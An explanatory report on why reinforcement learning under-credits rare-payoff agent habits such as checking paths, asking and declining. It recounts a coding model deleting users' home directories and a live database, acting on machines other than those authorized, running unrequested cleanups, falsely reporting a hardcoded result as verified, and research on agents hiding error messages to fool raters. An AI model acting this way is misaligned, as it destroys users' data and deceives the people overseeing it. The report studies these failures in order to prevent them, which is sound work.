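# Training AI Systems to Recover, Ask, Check and Hold Back When the Payoff Is Rarely Seen

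## The four behaviors and how training gives credit

An AI agent is a language model that acts as well as answers. It runs commands, edits files, reads the results and decides what to do next. Developers train agents largely by letting them attempt many tasks and strengthening whatever led to good results. This works well for skills that an agent needs on every task, but poorly for four other behaviors: recovering from an error, asking what the user meant, double-checking work, and declining an action that nobody can undo. Each has a small downside every time and helps only in unusual situations, so most of the attempts collected in training show the downside and no benefit.

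### The July 2026 file deletions

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026, and within days developers began reporting that the flagship, Sol, had deleted their files. They were using it in Codex, OpenAI's tool for letting a model write and run code, with full access to their computers. The investor and startup founder Matt Shumer lost most of a Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and keys. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), this happened on July 10 during a cleanup task, when a sub-agent (a helper the main agent starts for part of a job) got a location wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. This command erases a folder and everything in it without moving it to the Trash or asking for confirmation. Two more developers, Joey Kudish and Bruno Lemos, lost data in similar ways, as Ticong reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol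 Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (2026).

On July 16 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Most of the deletions happened when the user had switched on full access and was running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review. The model then tried to change HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary folder, but mistakenly deleted the real home directory instead.

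Developers commonly change HOME to test programs safely. Many programs write their settings wherever HOME points, so a developer can point it at an empty scratch folder and delete that folder afterward. This can delete the real home directory if the change never reaches the shell that runs the deletion, because `$HOME` still refers to the real directory there. Under the default settings, the damage would have been small. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a sandbox that typically confines the agent to its working folder, along with settings for when it must stop and ask. Shumer acknowledged having used full access, but Sottiaux said in the longer statement carried by Slashdot that the deletions were "not how we want the system to behave" even in that mode.

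A quick check of the path it was about to delete against the scratch folder it had meant to create would have let the agent prevent Shumer's loss. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a programmer's guide to working with coding agents, recommends checking the targets of any destructive command before running it. Its example is a tidy cleanup list for a JavaScript project, in which the last item is `~/`, shorthand for the home directory. A question would also have worked if it had included the full path, but "May I clean up the temporary files?" would probably have got a yes.

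OpenAI seems to have since built the check into Codex itself, which now verifies the target of a deletion before running it, according to a secondhand summary, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). It makes sense to have ordinary software do the checking where it can. But such software catches only the kinds of mistake its programmers foresaw, and many of an agent's mistakes involve no deletion command. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar accident with a model from Anthropic, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

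### One example of each behavior

GPT-5.6 Sol supplies an example of all four behaviors, mostly by leaving them out.

Recovering from an error means noticing that something has gone wrong and repairing or limiting the damage. When Shumer asked what had happened, Sol replied that it had noticed the running deletion and killed it, though many files were already gone (鹭羽, 2026, *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*). The incident database credits Shumer with stopping the process, so Sol's account may overstate its own role. Whoever stopped the deletion, it was too late for the recovery to be worth much.

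OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes a case from inside the company in which Sol should have asked a question. A user had authorized it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server), named 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. This may also have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6. Asking the user where the three machines were would have taken perhaps a minute of the user's time.

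The same document describes a failure to double-check. Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew otherwise. It looked again only after the user challenged the claim, and found that the script assigned the expected answer directly instead of computing it from the integral. Part of the fault is dishonesty, which extra checking does not cure. But running the calculation without the expected answer written into it would have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the draft.

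Declining is the behavior Kudish needed from Sol. Sol completed the task correctly, then began a cleanup Kudish hadn't requested and passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting from the home directory. If Sol had stopped after the task, the worst result would have been some stray files. Lemos's case was similar. According to 鹭羽, Lemos wanted a small set of test data to try out an app locally, and after running its tests Sol went on to clean up data and emptied a live database.

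OpenAI attributed such behavior to overeagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. Prompts that urged the model to persist made the behavior worse. It occurred even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' data. On OpenAI's test of that skill, Sol scored 0.83, down from 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The two tied at 0.44 on a combined measure that also required a correct solution, so that measure alone would not have shown the decline.

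Training can also improve these habits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra, released that September, drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the data used early in training to the later grading of the model's attempts, which is where rare payoffs cause trouble.

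### Rollouts, rewards and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, researchers call the model being trained the policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a coding agent, the state is everything it has to go on so far, including the user's request, the files it has opened and the output of each command. An action is whatever it writes next, such as a sentence to the user or a command like `rm -rf`. A rollout is one complete run of the policy on a task, including all its actions and their results. Because the policy chooses actions by probability, two rollouts on the same task can differ. For example, the agent might print a path before deleting it in one rollout and delete it immediately in another.

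Each rollout then receives a numerical reward. OpenAI (2025) said it trained the first Codex model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, partly so that it would run tests repeatedly until they passed. Suppose for simplicity that the reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail. This reward does not record whether the agent checked a path or asked a question. If the rollout runs in a container that the trainer discards afterward, the agent could wipe the home directory and still receive a reward of 1, as long as the tests pass.

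Automatic tests cannot measure everything that matters, so trainers also use comparisons. A rater, who may be a person, another model or a program, looks at two rollouts or answers and judges which is better, without saying by how much. From many such judgments the trainer fits a reward model, a second network that gives every rollout a score r. The scores have to predict the raters' choices, and the usual link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

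P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit the model, the trainer adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all comparisons.

The reward model learns how reliably raters prefer one response to another, but not how much is at stake, because the formula has no term for the size of a loss. If, in 99 of 100 comparisons, raters prefer a careful rollout to one that wiped a disk, the fitted gap between their rewards is about 4.6. The gap is the same if raters prefer a short answer to a slightly longer one just as often.

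Once every rollout has a reward, from tests or from a reward model, the trainer still has to decide which actions to make more likely. The raw number does not settle this, because a reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, handles the problem by running the policy several times on the same task and measuring each rollout against the rest. The group-relative advantage of rollout i is

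A(i) = (r(i) − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage, A(i), is positive and less likely if it is negative. The effect is stronger the further A(i) is from zero, but there is a limit on how far one update can move the policy. If three of four rollouts pass the tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +0.58, and the failure gets −1.73.

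When the reward comes only at the end, every action in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a check that made the attempt succeed is reinforced as much as an idle remark. Over many rollouts, the credit for idle remarks averages out because they appear in good and bad attempts alike. Checking gets lasting credit only if some groups contain rollouts that succeeded because of a check.

Suppose all four rollouts pass, but the trainer subtracts 0.01 from the reward of one of them for the time it spent checking a path. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The differences are a hundred times smaller than before, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same, at +0.58 for the three rollouts that skipped the check and −1.73 for the one that made it. The update therefore discourages the check as strongly as it discouraged failure in the first group. Some versions of GRPO don't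 divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the penalty small, but the update still discourages the check.

### When a behavior is worth its cost

Discouraging the check would be correct if the check were useless. To find out, we have to look beyond the four rollouts to the situations where it matters. A hard state is a situation, rare in ordinary use, where one of the four behaviors makes a large difference to the outcome, such as a deletion command whose path has come out wrong. Whether a behavior is worth using depends on three quantities. The chance p is how often a hard state occurs among the occasions when the agent could use the behavior. The stakes L are the loss the behavior prevents when a hard state occurs. The overhead c is the loss the behavior itself causes each time, needed or not, measured in the same unit as L.

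Over N occasions, an agent that never uses the behavior can expect to lose N × p × L. One that always uses it avoids that loss and pays N × c. The gain per occasion is therefore pL − c, and the behavior is worth its cost when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

The thresholds can differ widely, as some invented but plausible figures show. Suppose checking a path takes 5 seconds and a wrong deletion destroys two working days, or 57,600 seconds. The check is worthwhile if more than about one deletion in 11,500 would go wrong. If a year's work (about 2,000 hours) is at risk, the threshold falls to about one in 1.4 million. If a clarifying question interrupts the user for two minutes and a wrong guess wastes an hour, the question is worth asking only when the guess would be wrong more than once in 30 times. An agent that follows the rule will therefore check nearly every path it deletes but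 ask only when it has real doubt. Below the threshold the behavior is a nuisance, and OpenAI also tests its models for asking permission when the task is already clear.

OpenAI calls the July deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. That claim is about p and is not, by itself, a reason to skip the check.

In the rule, L covers only the damage the behavior prevents, so if a check catches four wrong paths in five, L includes only four fifths of the damage. For declining, c is the value of the action left undone, which is close to zero for an unrequested cleanup. Recovery fits the rule less well. Once an error message appears, p is nearly 1 and the decision to deal with it is easy, but errors are rare, so the system gets few chances to practice.

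Both p and L must be values the agent could reasonably have estimated before acting. In the July cases, for example, Lemos had made a backup by hand about an hour before Sol emptied the database, and Kudish also recovered from backups, but 鹭羽 reports that Shumer's files were beyond recovery. A rater who looked only at the final damage would judge Shumer's agent far more harshly than the other two, even though all three made much the same reckless move. Sol deserves no credit for the backups unless it knew about them.

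The same mistake can also penalize caution. If one deletion in 1,000 has a wrong path, checking the path will look like a waste of time in 999 rollouts out of 1,000. But if a wrong path would destroy two working days of work, each check takes 5 seconds and saves 58 on average. Outcome-based rewards would eventually reflect this if they counted the lost files, because over enough rollouts the average reward with the check overtakes the average without it. But a comparison covers only two rollouts, and a GRPO group often has no more than a dozen or so, so in nearly all of them the path will be right. Judging a check by what the agent knew beforehand also avoids rewarding every check, since an agent can usually tell whether it is deleting inside a disposable container or on a user's own machine, and p × L differs enormously between the two.

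Four kinds of method try to bring the missing benefit into training. The first samples rare, hard states more often than they would naturally occur. The second constructs scenarios in which a tool is certain to fail or a careless deletion does real harm. In the third, counterfactual rating, a rater judges an action by what follows from it and what would have followed from the alternative, usually with the help of simulation. The fourth uses rule-based bonuses, which reward the behavior itself under a stated rule, however the task turns out.

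## Measuring how much credit ordinary comparisons give

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder while tidying a project. It can delete the folder at once, or first show the user the full path and wait for approval. Confirming takes a minute of the user's time (c = 1). The path is wrong in one case out of 100 (p = 0.01), and a wrongly deleted folder takes 1,000 minutes, about two working days, to rebuild (L = 1,000). The user always notices a wrong path when the agent shows it. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

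An agent that always confirms takes 1 minute of the user's time per deletion. If it never confirms, the user loses 1,000 minutes on one deletion in 100, an average of 10 minutes each. Always confirming therefore saves the user an average of 9 minutes per deletion.

Comparisons, by contrast, favor deleting at once. Suppose a rater judges pairs of rollouts by their outcomes, where one rollout confirms the path before deleting and the other doesn't. In 99 of 100 pairs, both rollouts delete the right folder, and the confirming one loses because it took a minute longer. It wins only the pair in which the path was wrong. A reward model that can't distinguish wrong paths from right ones has to give confirming a 1% chance of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it therefore scores confirming ln(99), or about 4.6, below deleting at once.

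Several faults can cause a result like this, and they need different fixes. The data may contain too few wrong paths, or it may leave out how much loss each one caused. The rater may never see the loss. Once a policy has learned to avoid the loss, it may also stop producing the examples it learned from.

### Too few hard states

If one path in 100 is wrong, a trainer needs about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a wrong one, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Even then, in GRPO, the policy learns to confirm from that path only if some rollouts in the group confirm and others don't.

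Suppose the policy currently confirms 2% of the time, and the trainer runs groups of 8 rollouts that all face the same path. The chance that all eight skip the confirmation is 0.98^8, or 85%. The other 15% of groups are mixed. In 10,000 groups the trainer can expect:

| Path | Rollouts in the group | Number of groups | Effect on confirming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Some confirm, some don't | 15 | Encourages it |
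| Right | Some confirm, some don't | 1,477 | Discourages it |
| Wrong | All alike | 85 | None |
| Right | All alike | 8,423 | None |

About one group in 670 trains the agent to confirm, and about one in 7 trains it not to. The trainer needs about 2,000 groups, or 16,000 rollouts, for a 95% chance of at least one group that trains the agent to confirm. The 85 groups in the third row are especially wasteful because the agent deletes the wrong folder in all eight rollouts, every rollout gets the same terrible reward, and the update is zero.

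Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group of rollouts silent when all of them show a behavior or none do, because comparing them then gives no signal. If each rollout shows the behavior with probability q, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. They applied this formula, with q as the chance of a correct answer, to 215,608 math problems that a language model had attempted 64 times each. At the common group size of 8, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and at 64, 17% would still give none.

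Larger groups don't help much in the folder case. At 64 rollouts, about one group in 140 would teach confirming, but 72% of all groups would teach the reverse, so the ratio is still 99 to 1. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that throws out silent groups and samples new ones, saves computation on the last two rows of the table but doesn't change the ratio between the first two. To change that ratio, the trainer has to present wrong paths more often than they naturally occur, and can then correct for the distortion with importance weights.

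Rarity seems to hurt this kind of training even when the total number of important events stays the same. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to choose a partner. It met candidates one at a time, and some would not cooperate on any terms. When willing partners were rarer, the researchers made the episodes longer so that the agent could still expect up to 100 chances. The best possible reward was 50.

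The experiment compared PPO, the policy-gradient method that GRPO is based on, with an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the policy and moves toward those that score best over a whole episode. PPO was run with a small network and a larger one. When every partner was willing, all three setups reached medians between 45 and 48. When only one in ten was willing, the evolution strategy still averaged 46.2, but PPO fell to 35.7 with the larger network and 24.9 with the small one. PPO updated the policy on batches of 4,000 steps, so in the rare condition only about 400 steps per batch offered anything to gain, and the rest mostly added noise. The networks were tiny by the standards of language models, so the size of the drop probably doesn't carry over, but most hard states are also far rarer than one event in ten.

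Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish rare events, which happen whatever the agent does, from sparse rewards, which an agent may never find because it never takes the actions that lead to them. The folder has both problems, because wrong paths are rare and the benefit of confirming appears only if the policy happens to confirm on one of them.

### Wins and losses without amounts

More data would make up for the shortage but would not change the result, because a win worth 999 minutes would still count no more than a loss of one minute. Confirming would still lose 990,000 out of a million comparisons.

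Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such data. They call anything that affects the rater's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Here it is whether the path was wrong. They proved that with unlimited comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

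BC(a) = average over b of P(rater prefers a to b)

A third option makes the consequences easier to see. Let the agent also be able to decline and leave the user to delete the folder by hand, which always takes 5 minutes. When the path is right, deleting at once beats confirming, which beats declining. When the path is wrong, confirming is best and deleting at once is worst. Counting only contests with the other two options, the results are:

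| Option | Average loss in minutes | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | 0.99 |
| Confirm first | 1 | 0.505 |
| Decline | 5 | 0.005 |

The reward model gives its highest score to the option that loses the most time. Raising L from 1,000 minutes to a million would not change any number in the last column. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by showing that a Borda count is equivalent to ranking the options' outcomes within each situation and averaging each option's ranks. Losing the folder therefore counts as last place, however much was in it.

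A better algorithm can't recover the missing information. If L were 50 instead of 1,000, raters would make exactly the same choices in every pair, but confirming would take 1 minute to save an average of half a minute. The trainer should then discourage confirming instead of encouraging it, even though the data would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

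The learned order is right in some cases. Roughly, it is enough for the hidden context to add the same kind of random noise to every option, as a rater's passing moods might. The behaviors in this report don't meet that condition, because one option has a small, steady downside and the other a rare disaster. As the same researchers point out, ranking also keeps a small group with extreme preferences from dominating everyone else, which a trainer may well want in matters of taste.

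*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates the theorem for whole trajectories, the form an agent needs. Other work since 2023 has examined how much it matters in practice that comparisons don't record the strength of a preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) starts from the fact that raters' inconsistency carries some information, because people who hardly care choose almost at random, while people who care a lot nearly always choose the same way. Confirming could therefore come out ahead overall if raters cared so little about an extra minute that they picked the quicker rollout in fewer than 50.5% of the ordinary pairs, while always picking the confirming one when the path was wrong. But that margin is very thin, and an instruction to prefer the faster of two equally good rollouts would eliminate it. Careful raters make the problem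 worse because they notice the extra minute.

Gölz and colleagues also measured the worst case. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training delivers. If each user gives one comparison and prefers the best possible option to the worst 99.3% of the time, any training method can have a distortion of about 2.5 for some population of users. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the policy on a reward model fitted to comparisons. It can do much worse when the trainer limits how far the policy may move from the original model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a later reply by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The worst case over all possible populations may be a poor guide to ordinary disagreements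 between users. But the folder example is close to the unfavorable end, because the loss is a thousand times the cost and raters can easily see the cost.

The direct remedy is to ask raters how much better one answer is than the other. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to get the better of two chatbot answers instead of the worse one. Raters reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one example, the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message, and raters valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both answers were accurate but the better one was more formal, and raters valued the improvement at 0.13.

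The researchers then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On new prompts, the two gave the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% against 51.1%). Weighting the results by what people would pay widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%), as expected if its training gave more weight to other matters. The gains are modest, perhaps because chatbot answers seldom differ in value by a factor of a thousand.

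In the folder example, asking raters for amounts would correct the verdict. Ninety-nine raters would say that skipping the confirmation was worth 1 minute and one would say that confirming was worth 999, so the average would be (999 − 99) / 100 = 9 minutes in favor of confirming. But this result depends on the one rater. A batch of 100 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing no wrong path, and then the amounts favor skipping too.

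### How normalization discards the stakes

Even when a trainer gives rollouts numerical rewards, GRPO can lose the amounts when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one rollout in a group of 8 confirms. If the path is right, that rollout gets a reward of −1 and the others get 0. Its reward is 0.875 below the average and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its advantage is −2.65. If the path is wrong, it still gets −1, but the others get −1,000. Its reward is then 874 above the average and the standard deviation is 330, so its advantage is +2.65. The size of the single confirming rollout's advantage is 2.65 at any stakes, or 2.47 in some implementations that compute the standard deviation slightly differently.

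Over many such groups, 99% of which have a right path, the average advantage of confirming is −2.6. Without the division it is +7.9, which is the true gain of 9 minutes times 7/8. The factor of 7/8 arises because each rollout is included in the average it is compared with. The division therefore makes training discourage confirming when it would otherwise encourage it.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward, so the trainer again has only comparisons to work from. Making the penalty for the extra minute tiny doesn't help, just as it didn't help to deduct only 0.01 for checking a path. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an experiment that added a small extra reward to the training of language-model agents. In groups where every attempt had failed, normalization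 canceled the factor meant to keep that reward small, and the measured advantages had magnitudes of 5 to 9.

Some evidence favors leaving the division out. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better and more varied answers without it when the reward came from a reward model, whose scores are noisy and close together. Removing the division made little difference when rewards were rare but exact. But the division helped in a simulation by Bay and Yearick, where GRPO reached a 99% success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 88% for the version that doesn't divide.

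Undivided advantages are also awkward to train on. Most are near −0.9, with an occasional +874, and the usual limits on update size shrink the effect of the large value but not the small ones. If those limits are tight enough, the updates again fail to reflect the stakes. A trainer who removes the division should check how much of a large advantage still affects the policy.

### Losses the rater never sees

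In the examples so far, the rater has always known how the deletion turned out. But often the user discovers the missing folder a week later, after the response has been rated. Clarifying questions are at a disadvantage for the same reason, since raters tend to mark them down before anyone has seen how the answers help.

Let v be the fraction of losses that the rater notices. The measured gain from confirming is then v × p × L − c, or 10v − 1 in the example, which is zero at v = 0.1. If raters miss more than nine in ten lost folders, the comparisons will favor skipping the confirmation even if raters report amounts perfectly, and more data of the same kind won't help. Showing raters both rollouts gives some protection, because the user in the confirming rollout replies that the path is wrong, and the rater can work out from this that the other rollout deleted the wrong folder. A user who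 rates one finished session doesn't have that information.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically what happens when the policy sees everything and the rater sees only part of it. In their main example, an agent installs two pieces of software and the rater reads a log of the results. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard its error messages. If the second installation fails with an error, the log shows the failure unless the agent has hidden it. When the error is hidden, the log shows nothing for that installation, and the rater can't tell whether it failed or the agent never attempted it. The policy that hides errors scores best unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is likely enough when the log shows nothing. In one of the settings they ran, the policy learned to hide errors even though the simulated rater assigned a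 50% probability to a hidden failure in that case.

The researchers call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy raises its score by making the rater overestimate the result. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when the policy does worse in reality in order to keep the rater from underestimating the result. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so a rater who distrusts an empty log teaches the agent to print long reports that nobody wants. They proved that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, then a policy that is optimal for such a rater but not in reality must show at least one of the two failures.

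When an agent tidies the folder, a trusting rater gives a high score to a cheerful closing message that doesn't list the files it deleted. A distrustful rater may train the agent to print pages of evidence about every path, including paths in a scratch folder that the agent created a minute earlier.

Telling the training method what the rater can and can't see partly helps. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best policy. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices fitted several reward functions equally well, so even unlimited comparisons would not have distinguished them. The cases were tiny, and the rater was a formula, so the researchers knew its beliefs exactly, as they never could with a person. Showing the rater more, such as a list of every file that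 changed, is a more reliable fix. Lang and colleagues also mention a compromise that takes less work, in which raters examine some rollouts fully and the rest only in part.

### Disasters that stop happening

Even if the trainer solves these problems and the policy learns to confirm, training usually continues for other skills, and the habit may not last.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed this with deep Q-networks, which learn from stored past experience to predict the future reward of each action. In a simple game they designed, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off and dies if it goes too far. The solution is to walk right when below a certain height and left when above it. The network soon learned this and the player stopped dying, but with further training the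 network began always walking right, and the player died again. On a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network settled into a constant rate of failures.

The network's success caused the problem. Once the player stopped falling, no new falls entered the store of past experience, and the old ones eventually dropped out. The network then had no examples to keep its predictions near the edge accurate, while the reward for height still encouraged the player to climb. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty has no effect once the store contains no falls. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because falls make up an ever smaller share of that experience.

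Lipton and colleagues tried drawing the stored disasters more often during updates and found no improvement, which suggests that resampling alone may not be enough. They had more success with a second network, the fear model, which predicted whether a disaster was a few steps away. They trained it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, kept the dangerous ones permanently, and subtracted its prediction from the reward. On the hill, no player with a fear model died after the first 14 runs. On the pole task, the model had to predict disasters further ahead, because five moves' warning was too short to correct the cart.

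They did not test language models, and GRPO works differently because it normally discards rollouts soon after using them, but that leaves it with no store of old disasters. The folder arithmetic also suggests that the habit of confirming would be unstable. Suppose the policy now confirms 98% of the time. The chance of a mixed group is the same as at 2%, so the table of 10,000 groups still applies. One group in 670 contains a rollout that skipped the confirmation and lost the folder, while one in 7 contains a rollout that skipped it and saved a minute. With normalized advantages, the policy drifts back toward skipping.

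At 100% there would be no drift and no signal. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, the share of silent groups rose toward 100% as the policy mastered its problems.

When an agent asks for confirmation and the user answers "no, not that folder", the hard state has occurred even though nobody lost anything. Counting these refusals along with lost folders shows that p is still 0.01. A trainer who counts only lost folders will mistakenly conclude that wrong paths have become rare and that confirming is a waste of time.

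### Finding the cause in a training run

The first step is to find out whether confirming before a deletion deserves more credit. Developers can sample deletions from ordinary use and record whether each path was the one the user meant. Refusals, restores from backup and deletions stopped halfway all count as wrong paths. If the sample contains no wrong paths, their true rate p may still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of deletions, at 95% confidence. Confirming is worthwhile when p is above c / L, which is 1 in 1,000 here, so it takes about 3,000 deletions without a wrong path to conclude that confirming isn't worth a minute.

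The trainer can estimate L from the time users spent on repairs, listing very large losses separately because a few of them will dominate the average. To estimate c, the trainer can measure the wait between question and answer and add something for the interruption. If p × L is smaller than c, training should discourage the behavior, and the trainer can stop here.

Otherwise, developers can take several thousand groups from the training run and mark which rollouts confirmed and which paths were wrong. They should identify wrong paths by comparing the disk before and after, because the rater's verdict is one of the things being tested. They can then count the mixed groups with wrong paths and those with right paths. Across all the mixed groups, they can calculate the average reward of confirming rollouts minus that of the others, and the average advantage that training gave the confirming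 rollouts. If the run used comparisons, there are no rewards to average, so they have to compare the reward model's scores with p × L − c instead.

| What the trainer finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| In mixed groups with wrong paths, the rater doesn't favor confirming | The rater can't see the loss |
| The rater favors confirming there, but only a handful of such groups exist | Hard states are too rare |
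| There are plenty of such groups and the rewards favor confirming on average, but the advantages or fitted scores don't | The method discards amounts |
| Earlier versions of the policy confirmed more often on the same wrong paths | The policy is forgetting |

Checking the rows in this order makes sense because a loss that the rater can't see distorts every later figure. The trainer can confirm a visibility problem by giving raters the same pairs again with a list of changed files and counting how many verdicts change. To check for forgetting, the trainer needs to keep a fixed set of wrong-path tasks out of training and run every saved version of the policy on them.

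If nobody can mark the hard states, distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan and colleagues) gives a rougher indication. It fits a range of possible scores to each answer, rather than a single score, and measures how much of the variation the visible text explains. In their test, the figure was 0.89 for comparisons about helpfulness and 0.77 for comparisons about harmlessness, but fell to 0.53 when the two were mixed without labels. A low figure means that something outside the reward model's input is deciding the comparisons. It doesn't show what the stakes were, because the comparisons never included them.

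More than one cause can apply, and which one to fix can depend on the length of the run. After 1,000 groups in the folder example, the trainer can expect one or two mixed groups with a wrong path, and has a 22% chance of none. At that point the obstacle is the shortage of such groups, and removing the division by the spread would help only if one happened to turn up. After 10,000 groups there are about 15. The rewards now favor confirming by about 9 minutes on average, but confirming's normalized advantage averages about −2.5, so the division is now the problem to fix.

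## Sampling hard states more often

When a training run contains too few wrong paths to teach the model to confirm, the simplest remedy is to add more. Suppose the trainer raises the share of deletions with a wrong path from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. In 10,000 groups of 8 rollouts, the number of groups where the path is wrong and only some rollouts confirm then rises from 15 to about 746. The trainer needs about 300 rollouts, instead of 16,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such group.

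The agent then trains in an environment where paths are wrong 50 times as often as in reality. Importance sampling corrects for this.

### Importance weights

Let p(s) be the natural probability of a state s, q(s) the probability with which training samples it, and ℓ(s) the loss that occurs there. The average loss in ordinary use is the sum of p(s) × ℓ(s) over all states. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(s) doesn't change the sum:

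average loss = Σ p(s) × ℓ(s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × ℓ(s)

The right-hand side is an average over states drawn with probability q. The trainer can therefore sample from q, multiply each loss by the importance weight w(s) = p(s) / q(s), and still get the correct average for ordinary use. If a state is sampled 50 times as often as it occurs in ordinary use, its loss is multiplied by 1/50.

In the folder example, an agent that never confirms loses 1,000 minutes on one deletion in 100 and nothing on the rest. If half the sampled paths are wrong, a wrong path has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and a right path has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. Each lost folder then counts as 20 minutes instead of 1,000. Half the sampled deletions lose a folder and the other half lose nothing, so the average loss is still 10 minutes.

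The benefit is precision. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, falls by a factor of 99:

natural sampling: 0.99 × (0 − 10)² + 0.01 × (1,000 − 10)² = 9,900

half wrong paths, weighted: 0.5 × (0 − 10)² + 0.5 × (20 − 10)² = 100

The typical error of an average over n samples is √(variance / n). To estimate the loss to within about a minute, the trainer needs 9,900 natural deletions but only 100 resampled ones. The reduction grows as events become rarer. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calculates that plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate to within 10%.

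The variance is smallest when q is proportional to p × ℓ. Here that means sampling only wrong paths. Each would have a weight of 0.01, every weighted loss would be exactly 10 minutes, and one sample would be enough. But the trainer would already need to know p to compute that weight, and would never see how much time confirming takes when the path is right.

### When the weights matter

An agent that can tell a wrong path from a right one doesn't need the weights during training. It should confirm on wrong paths and delete immediately on right ones, however often each occurs, so sampling changes only how much practice it gets with each. Adding the weights would cancel the extra practice, because each wrong-path example would count only 1/99 as much as a right-path example.

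If the agent can't tell them apart, it has to use one habit for both, and the best habit depends on how common wrong paths are. The table shows the average gain a trainer would measure from always confirming, for the usual folder and for one that takes only 50 minutes to rebuild.

| Sampling | L = 1,000 minutes | L = 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (1% wrong) | +9 | −0.5 |
| Half wrong, with weights | +9 | −0.5 |
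| Half wrong, no weights | +499 | +24 |

For the folder that is quicker to rebuild, confirming takes more time than it saves on average, but training without weights would teach the agent to confirm every time. At p = 0.01, a one-minute confirmation is worthwhile only if the folder takes more than 100 minutes to rebuild, but an agent trained without weights learns to ask about any folder that takes more than 2 minutes.

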